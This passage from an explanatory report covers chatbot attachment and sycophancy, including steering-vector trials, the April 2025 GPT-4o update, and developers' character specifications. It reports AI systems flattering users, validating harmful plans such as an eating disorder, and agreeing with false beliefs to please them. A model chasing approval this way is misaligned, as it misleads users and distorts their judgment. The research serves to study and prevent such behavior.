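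The paper's first version, in March 2025, reported that voice and topic made some difference. In the revised version of October 2025, neither had a significant effect. What did go with worse results was how much people chose to use the chatbot:

| Outcome | Effect of the assigned voice or topic | Among people who chose to use it more |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Not significant | Higher |
| Socializing with real people | Not significant | Lower |
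| Emotional dependence | Not significant | Higher |
| Problematic use | Not significant | Higher |

Only the middle column comes from random assignment. Each of the three ways of communicating had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations 80 percent of the time. A large effect of voice is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without it.

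The last column is harder to interpret because heavy use might make people lonely, but lonely people might also talk to a chatbot more. Comparing people who started the month equally lonely doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start chatting for an hour a night, even if the chatting does them no harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found the association in both directions.

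Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, found the same pattern in data from ChatGPT. In both datasets, comparatively heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more markers of emotional dependence and reported less socializing. The ChatGPT data make it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of paid volunteers, but they can't establish cause and effect either. The trial's volunteers had only 31,857 conversations in total, or a little more than one a day each, so most of them used the chatbot far less than someone who talks to one for hours every night.

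To test whether heavy chatbot use does harm, researchers would have to control how much participants use the chatbot. They could, for example, limit half the participants to ten minutes a day and set no limit for the rest.

### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's personality instead. They wanted to vary, in small steps, how strongly it behaved like a friend. Instructions in a prompt are a poor tool for this because users can talk a model out of them, so the team changed the model's internal workings, in three steps:

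1. They collected thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one.
2. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely when added to the model's internal activity.
3. During each conversation, they added the vector at one layer of the model, multiplied by a dose, λ:

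new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it is friendliest, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In an invented example, if someone mentions a bad day at work, a model at −1 might list ways to manage stress, while a model at +1 might say it had been thinking about them and recall a bad day of its own. The relationship-seeking versions used humor, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and signaled that they were invested in the user.

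In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether people discussed their own emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation with the model and, about a month later, answered more questions.

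The table below compares average ratings over the month on scales from 0 to 100. The final row instead comes from a question about people's plans at the end of the trial.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
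| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People liked the friendlier versions more and felt better understood by them, but did not find them more helpful. The reliance ratings combine wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. Someone who talks about a difficult marriage will probably get more advice they can act on than someone who debates rail policy, so part of the 8.6-point difference may reflect ordinary usefulness.

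Liking and attachment both peaked at a friendliness dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of +0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the dose that produced the most attachment.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

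Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want a drug more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of the same pattern in chatbot users.

Liking clearly faded. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Their ratings of the friendly versions then fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. After 19 more sessions, the gap had shrunk to:

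11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

Slightly more than half of that change came from people coming to like the distant versions more. Developers often train models on which of two replies people prefer in a single sitting. That method will overrate friendliness, because people like it most at the start.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. The main measure of wanting was agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Users of relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average. Scores rose in every group, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Some participants may also have been sorry that the study was ending, since it paid £12 an hour and 93 percent of participants enjoyed it. That could explain much of the overall rise, but not the difference between groups.

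Sadness did rise faster with friendlier versions, by 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The relationship-seeking doses averaged 0.75 and the relationship-avoiding ones −0.75, a difference of 1.5, so over the three weeks between the first and last measurements the extra growth comes to:

0.61 × 1.5 × 3 ≈ 2.7 points

This effect is small on a 100-point scale and only just statistically significant (p = .045). A friendlier chatbot made people more attached to it, but there is only weak evidence that their attachment kept growing faster.

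Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team calls a signal of dependency formation. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or roughly 25 percent compared with 21 percent, as inferred from the published figures. One more person showed it for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version instead of policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

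These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the sorting depends on the direction of change, not its size. Someone whose enjoyment fell by two points and whose sadness rose by two would count. The friendlier versions' ratings also started higher, so they had further to fall.

The results for well-being are much firmer. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and general well-being. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny effect in either direction. Relationship-seeking also made no significant difference to loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this benefit shrank over the month.

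Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group was a little better. The researchers therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm. They did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the comparison with people who talked to the AI once is only suggestive.

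### Attachment without proof of addiction

Kirk's team found effects of the chatbot's design and Fang's team at MIT did not, but the two trials measured different things. Kirk's team had twice as many participants, made a bigger change to the model and asked mainly about attachment. Fang's team measured emotional dependence and found no significant effect of voice or topic on it. Together, the trials show that a chatbot's personality can affect how attached people become, but not that it makes them dependent.

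Neither trial was well suited to showing dependence. Kirk's participants were limited to one short conversation each weekday, so they could not lose control of their use. The MIT participants could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, so the researchers could not tell whether heavy use was a cause or a symptom of dependence.

Some psychologists doubt that "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful idea. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux questioned it in a 2025 paper in *Addictive Behaviors*, *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. Even UKAT, a company that sells rehab programs for compulsive AI use, includes the paper in the reading list on its web page *What Is AI Addiction?*. The skeptics have a good case on measurement. If a questionnaire replaces "smartphone" with "ChatGPT" and someone gets a high score, the result may only mean that they use ChatGPT a lot. An addiction diagnosis would normally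 require evidence that the person has lost control and is being harmed, which a month of mild sadness does not show.

Smaller studies have the same gap. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Microsoft researchers followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations. Perceived attachment to AI rose significantly, but the widower is attached too.

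Some people do describe more serious problems. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people describing their own addictive use. She attributes the appeal to chatbots granting almost any request instantly and with little effort. Such posts are good evidence that some people's use interferes with their daily lives, but not of how common the problem is, because the people who write them are those worried about their use.

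Trials of the general public could also miss severe dependence if it is rare. If one person in 500 became seriously dependent within a month, Kirk's main trial would have included about four such people, too few to noticeably change the averages. Among the more than a billion people who use AI, the same rate would mean more than two million people. The trials therefore support the skeptics about typical users, but they offer little reassurance about lonely people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day.

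### Which features of counseling could matter

A chatbot that uses MI shares some features with the friendlier versions in Kirk's trial, such as showing interest in the person and making them feel understood. It doesn't need the others. An MI counselor can do the job without telling stories about their own life, and a chatbot has no life to tell stories about. MI also has habits that should make dependence less likely: it is usually brief, it works toward a plan, and it draws on strengths the client already has. Few of these features have had a proper test:

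| Feature | Randomized test of its effect on attachment or dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of emotion and experience | Only together with other friendly behavior | More attachment |
| Emotional or personal topics | Yes, in both trials | More reliance in Kirk's trial; no significant effect in the MIT trial |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Yes, in Kirk's trial | Mostly no effect |
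| Constant availability | No | Unknown |
| Validation without friction | Not separately | Unknown |
| Few sessions | No | Unknown |
| A planned ending | No | Unknown |
| Stress on the person's own resources | No | Unknown |

Memory mostly had no effect on participants' attachment to the AI, which is unexpected because a chatbot that remembers someone's troubles would seem much easier to get attached to. Participants did notice the difference. Those whose AI had memory rated its recall at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those without, and saw it as slightly more like a friend. One reason memory didn't affect attachment more may be that friendliness creates an impression of memory. Even among people whose AI remembered nothing, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalized than the distant ones. Four weeks of short chats also give a model little to remember, so years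 of shared history could still make a difference.

Constant availability is probably the most important untested feature. *Human 2.0?* describes a study in which Replika users said their AI friends were always available and usually agreed with them, and also that the apps could become addictive. A human counselor has other clients and goes home at night, so a client has to manage alone until the next appointment. The wait is frustrating, but it gives the client practice at coping and a reason to call someone else. Researchers could test the effect of availability cheaply by giving some users a chatbot that closes at 10 p.m.

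Indirect evidence supports keeping counseling brief. After a month of conversations with relationship-seeking versions of the AI, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later. The odds that people chose to say goodbye to the AI were also about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one, even though saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. A chatbot that helps with one decision over a few sessions may therefore carry less risk than one designed for daily use, although some people would start again with another problem.

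Planning the end of a series of conversations may not prevent sadness. Kirk's participants knew when the trial would finish, but they were still sadder in the last week. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, 16 percent felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. An ending could be warm without inviting more attachment, for instance by reviewing what the person has managed to do and who can help them next. MIBot sums up before it closes a session, but nobody has tested whether that affects how much people want to come back.

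Encouraging people to rely on their own strengths and on other people is the part of MI most directly opposed to dependence. In the Chinese vaccine trial, parents with a chatbot were more likely than others to consult a health professional, which suggests a chatbot can encourage people to seek help from others. But asking a nurse about a vaccine is easier than telling a friend about a divorce, so a trial of emotional support would need to count people's conversations with friends and family as well as ask how lonely they felt.

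The effect of validation is hard to isolate because warmth and flattery tend to occur together. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. People may have become attached to the friendlier versions because they were warm, agreeable, or both.

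## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: validation without judgment

When Kirk and colleagues made a model friendlier, it also became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear even when it was untrue or against their interests. ChatGPT showed both traits in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

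### Praise for everything

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. Users soon complained about flattery. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

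Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

People tend to share the most absurd replies, so these examples don't show how common the problem was. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms the general pattern. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

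By Sunday OpenAI had decided that there was a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so even a few days of bad replies could reach many people.

### How approval turns into agreement

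The earlier account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a blogger, called that account relatively thin. The later one is more useful because it explains how OpenAI trains its models after they have learned from text:

1. The model receives a message and writes replies to it.
2. Several reward signals score each reply, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
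3. OpenAI gives some signals more weight than others.
4. Training adjusts the model so that replies with high scores become more likely.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One reply questions the plan and the other calls it brave. The scores run from 0 to 1:

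| | Careful reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| User approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Total if approval counts for 50 percent | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the other once approval counts for more than 37.5 percent of the total. The replies themselves stay the same, so a change in weighting can favor flattery without anyone at the company intending it.

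A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, but not why. They may have liked its kind tone, its agreement or both. If the two often occur together in replies that people like, training will strengthen both, and the model will learn to agree warmly. Rating replies immediately makes this worse, because a user can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant but may not find out for a year that the restaurant it endorsed was a bad investment.

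OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to catching this. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. It was judging the update partly by the same kind of approval it had trained the model to get. Kirk's trial suggested that short tests also tend to overrate friendliness. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off", but the company released it because users in the A/B tests liked it. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision.

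The approval signal is the most likely cause, but OpenAI has not shown that it was the only one. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Neither account reports results from training the same model without the new signal.

### An affirmation and a sycophantic reply

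Affirmation is a core skill in MI, but a counselor can affirm someone without agreeing with them. A chatbot with a counselor's manner therefore won't necessarily end up like the April model.

Suppose a user writes that they stopped taking their antidepressants two weeks ago without telling their doctor. They have noted down their mood every day since, they feel clearer than they have in years, and they are proud of themselves. Here are two invented replies, divided by what each part responds to:

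| Part of the message | Sycophantic reply | Reply in the style of MI |
|---|---|---|
| The pride | "I'm so proud of you!" | "You feel clearer than you have in years, and you're proud of that." |
| The effort | "It takes real courage to take back control of your life." | "Noting down your mood every day takes discipline." |
| The belief that stopping worked | "Feeling this good shows you never needed them." | "May I add something? Depression can return later than two weeks, and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms." |
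| The plan to stay off the medicine | "You know your body better than any doctor." | "What would you think of showing your notes to your doctor this week?" |

Both replies are warm. The MI reply praises the notes, which took effort and will be useful whatever the doctor recommends. It neither praises the decision to stop nor scolds the user for it. The sycophantic reply treats the pride as proof that the decision was right and gives the user a reason not to check.

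A strict counselor would wait for an answer to "May I add something?" before going on. A chatbot could do the same with most information, but it should mention a serious danger even if the user says no.

Counting MI-consistent utterances might not show which reply is better. The sycophantic reply sides with the user and contains no warnings or unrequested advice, so it could score 100 percent under the rules that Ali and colleagues used for MIBot. The MI reply could lose a point if a coder coded its medical information as a warning.

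### Training models to be warmer

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the update whether warmth alone makes a model agree too readily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

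Each warm model answered the same questions as its original version, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or a wrong guess at the answer. The table gives the gap between the warm models and the originals:

| What the message contained | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
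|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got 4 to 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a substantial increase. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. That is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and task.

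The effect of sadness is worrying for anyone building a counseling chatbot. In one illustration, a user says they have been feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and these models' accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. The warm models' shorter replies accounted for little of the gap in accuracy. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt, without retraining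 it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The experiment doesn't show that a warm model has to agree with people. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy, informality and words such as "we". Their rewritten replies may have taught the models to validate users as well as be kind to them. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but did not test this. Good MI transcripts would be an obvious source if developers could get enough of them.

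Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar and found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into producing harmful output, a problem that had not shown up in the refusal test used by Ibrahim and colleagues. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. They suggest that the damage may come from the examples developers choose and not from empathy itself. In ordinary warm conversations the user is usually pleasant, so a model has little chance to learn to be kind without giving way.

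### What agreement does to people

A chatbot's advice about a quarrel is usually harder to check than a claim about the shape of the Earth, and it is based only on the user's side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done.

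On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. This selection set the human rate at zero, which makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical quarrel. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time.

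In one of the milder cases, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Its reply resembles an affirmation because it praises a good intention, but it also excuses the person from doing anything differently.

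Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, if the AI took their side:

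| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, label varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones, but they were still significant after a single conversation. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. When the AI had expressed disapproval, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent when it had supported them.

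A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply didn't matter either, although they trusted the AI less. The harm came from the endorsement, so a developer can't fix a sycophantic model by making it sound more businesslike. Together with the work by Ibrahim and colleagues, these results suggest that warmth is risky mainly because training a model to be warm can also make it more likely to agree with users.

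Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorses with one that disapproves and had no neutral group, so some of the difference they found may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

This is a problem for MI because a counselor who reflects "You felt he had it coming" means only to show understanding, but the client may hear agreement. A chatbot probably needs to do more than withhold approval. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so one remedy would be to ask about it, for example, "How do you think the evening looked to him?" This leaves the judgment to the user but makes it harder to ignore the other person's side.

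In the experiments, people said they would be more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser. That is not the "dependence" named in the paper's title, but it does give companies a reason to tolerate sycophancy, since the same replies that distort people's judgment also make them want to return.

Both papers came out in spring 2026 but tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5 by that April, so a figure such as 51 percent is not an estimate for the models people use in December 2026. Developers have had good reason to reduce flattery since the update, and newer models may well endorse less often. The results about people should hold up better, because they depend on what a reply says, not which model wrote it.

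### Promises and lawsuits

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It named emotional over-reliance as a risk and said it was researching it, but admitted that this research was not yet part of its launch process. It set no target for reducing reliance.

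In November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven lawsuits against OpenAI, which include claims of wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The lawsuits therefore concern the model as a whole, not just the version that OpenAI withdrew after a few days.

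In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of encouraging suicide among vulnerable people and of addicting minors to a tool that "feigns human compassion". Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states mainly accuse the company of making deceptive safety claims. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. California sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and Texas has also sued.

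OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. In a statement to reporters, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that "while no system can be perfect", it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though this figure reveals little about the few who spend hours on it.

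These are allegations, and the research supports some of them much better than others:

| Allegation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable | OpenAI admits that the April 2025 update was, and that it had given approval too much influence |
| It did so to win trust and keep people using it | OpenAI describes a mistake; nothing it has published shows such a plan |
| Agreeable replies distort users' judgment | Randomized experiments support this for everyday conflicts |
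| ChatGPT makes people dependent | Month-long trials found attachment to friendly models but did not establish dependence |
| ChatGPT caused delusions, self-harm or suicide | No experiment could ethically test this; it depends on the facts of each case |

The experiments make the most serious allegation more plausible but don't prove it. If an AI's support can make an ordinary person more certain that they were right in a quarrel, it could also strengthen a delusion. But someone who is becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them, and might have become just as ill without it. To judge a particular case, a court would need the full conversations, the person's medical history, and evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

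## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft specify the way an assistant treats people

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to test its models for sycophancy. Such tests need a standard, which developers set in a character specification, a written account of how a model should behave and what it should value. OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Anthropic published a full constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct that September. In writing these documents, the companies had to settle questions that Miller and Rollnick settled for counselors, such as whose goal a conversation serves and what to do when someone seems about to make a mistake.

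### OpenAI's rules on intent and agency

OpenAI's new Model Spec has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Each rule under these headings has a level, which determines who can change it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes the five levels:

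| Level | Who or what can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | No instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, depending on the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds an app on the model |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | The context, if it clearly implies a different preference |

OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at the guideline level, so that users have the most freedom and the model doesn't become overprotective.

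In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful where people most need help, and that one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI says the model can raise something the user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, and help them think it through. But it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

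One of OpenAI's examples is a clear case of ambivalence. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation to place the order without comment, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would prefer to wait a little before deciding.

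An MI counselor might ask why the user made the rule, which would favor keeping it. OpenAI's question doesn't take a side, which seems right for someone who asked for a cake, not counseling. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. This one would become hard if the user confirmed a deliberate exception five nights in a row. The model could then point out the pattern once and ask whether the rule still suits them, but the example doesn't cover that case.

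OpenAI also wants the model to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. MIBot failed to do this when it described a smoker as excited about redecorating, which the smoker had not said.

### Where the warmth went

OpenAI has gradually stopped specifying warmth. Its announcement of an earlier version of the Model Spec described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In August 2026 the Model Spec still had sections headed "Be warm" and "Love humanity". OpenAI removed both headings in October, along with most of the guidance on style, and now leaves style largely to users' preferences.

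Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is not a style. He has a point about that, but the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warmer models made more mistakes, give OpenAI some support. A developer could therefore sensibly drop the instruction to sound warm and keep the one to care about people. OpenAI has kept a value called care, but the summary of it in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a conscientious professional more than a warm one. According to that summary, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

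Leaving style to users could bring flattery back, since many people like it. OpenAI tries to prevent this by making objectivity the default. Users can ask the model to take a side, but it should not take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). On the day it published the document, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language" (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The change came 18 months after the GPT-4o update and did not apply to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

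OpenAI treats reliance mostly as a matter of agency. If someone wants to learn a skill but asks for finished work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should also encourage contact with other people, as far as this fits the user's goals, and not become a substitute for relationships. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had a section on respecting users' real-world ties, so this concern predates the reorganization.

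### Anthropic's trusted friend

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read. The company uses words normally reserved for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because it expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. OpenAI mostly gives rules for action, while Anthropic mostly describes a character. Mowshowitz thinks the October changes widened this difference.

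In its guidance on engagement, Anthropic notes that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment". It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic also wants people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is a less reliable test. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the replies that made them worse at judging their own quarrels, so they might well have left feeling better off.

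The constitution has a stricter test for reliance: whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, but should also help them find other support. By this test, the translator's reliance on a chatbot to check idioms is acceptable, but the reliance of the woman who has tried three times to cut down is not, because she has already reflected and wants to stop.

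Anthropic's definition of manipulation is close to the one used earlier for companion apps. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude can narrow its tasks or give it a persona, but they can't direct it to work against users through false urgency or emotional exploitation. A company that told Claude to make users of its companion app feel guilty each time they said goodbye would be breaking Anthropic's rules, even if the users had agreed to it.

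Anthropic wants Claude to disagree openly and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Amanda Askell, who led the writing of the constitution, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring about them, if it isn't harsh. Once Claude has expressed a concern, the user usually still decides. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean toward respecting their autonomy. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of danger.

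### Microsoft's emphasis on control

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, the education technology magazine THE Journal reported in September 2026. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These provisions suit agents that act on someone's behalf better than they suit a conversation about a divorce, but they still bear on how a chatbot treats people. A model that has to accept being shut down should not plead with a user who wants to log off. Microsoft would need to state this explicitly, because closing a chat window is not the same as shutting down a model.

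Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, addressed emotional behavior more directly in an August 2025 essay, which argued that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person. In his view, an AI should not claim to have feelings or win sympathy by claiming to suffer. This position would rule out the companion that told a user it existed solely for them, and it fits the evidence on attachment from Kirk's trial.

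Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was released. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027, so nobody can judge yet whether the code changes how a model behaves.

### How these compare with motivational interviewing

OpenAI and Anthropic have written enough about conversation to set beside MI:

| Element of MI | Closest guidance from OpenAI | Closest guidance from Anthropic |
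|---|---|---|
| An agreed goal | Work out what the user is trying to achieve, and check if it conflicts with an earlier wish | Look for the aim behind a request without assuming too much |
| Permission before advice | Don't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture | Don't moralize when nobody asked, but volunteer information the person would want |
| The person's own reasons | Help users reflect, and separate what they said from what the model inferred | Support independent thinking, and appeal to feelings only if they are relevant |
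| Autonomy | Raise concerns, then leave the decision to the user | Respect decisions that are the person's own to make |
| A planned ending | Encourage contact with other people | Help people find other sources of support |

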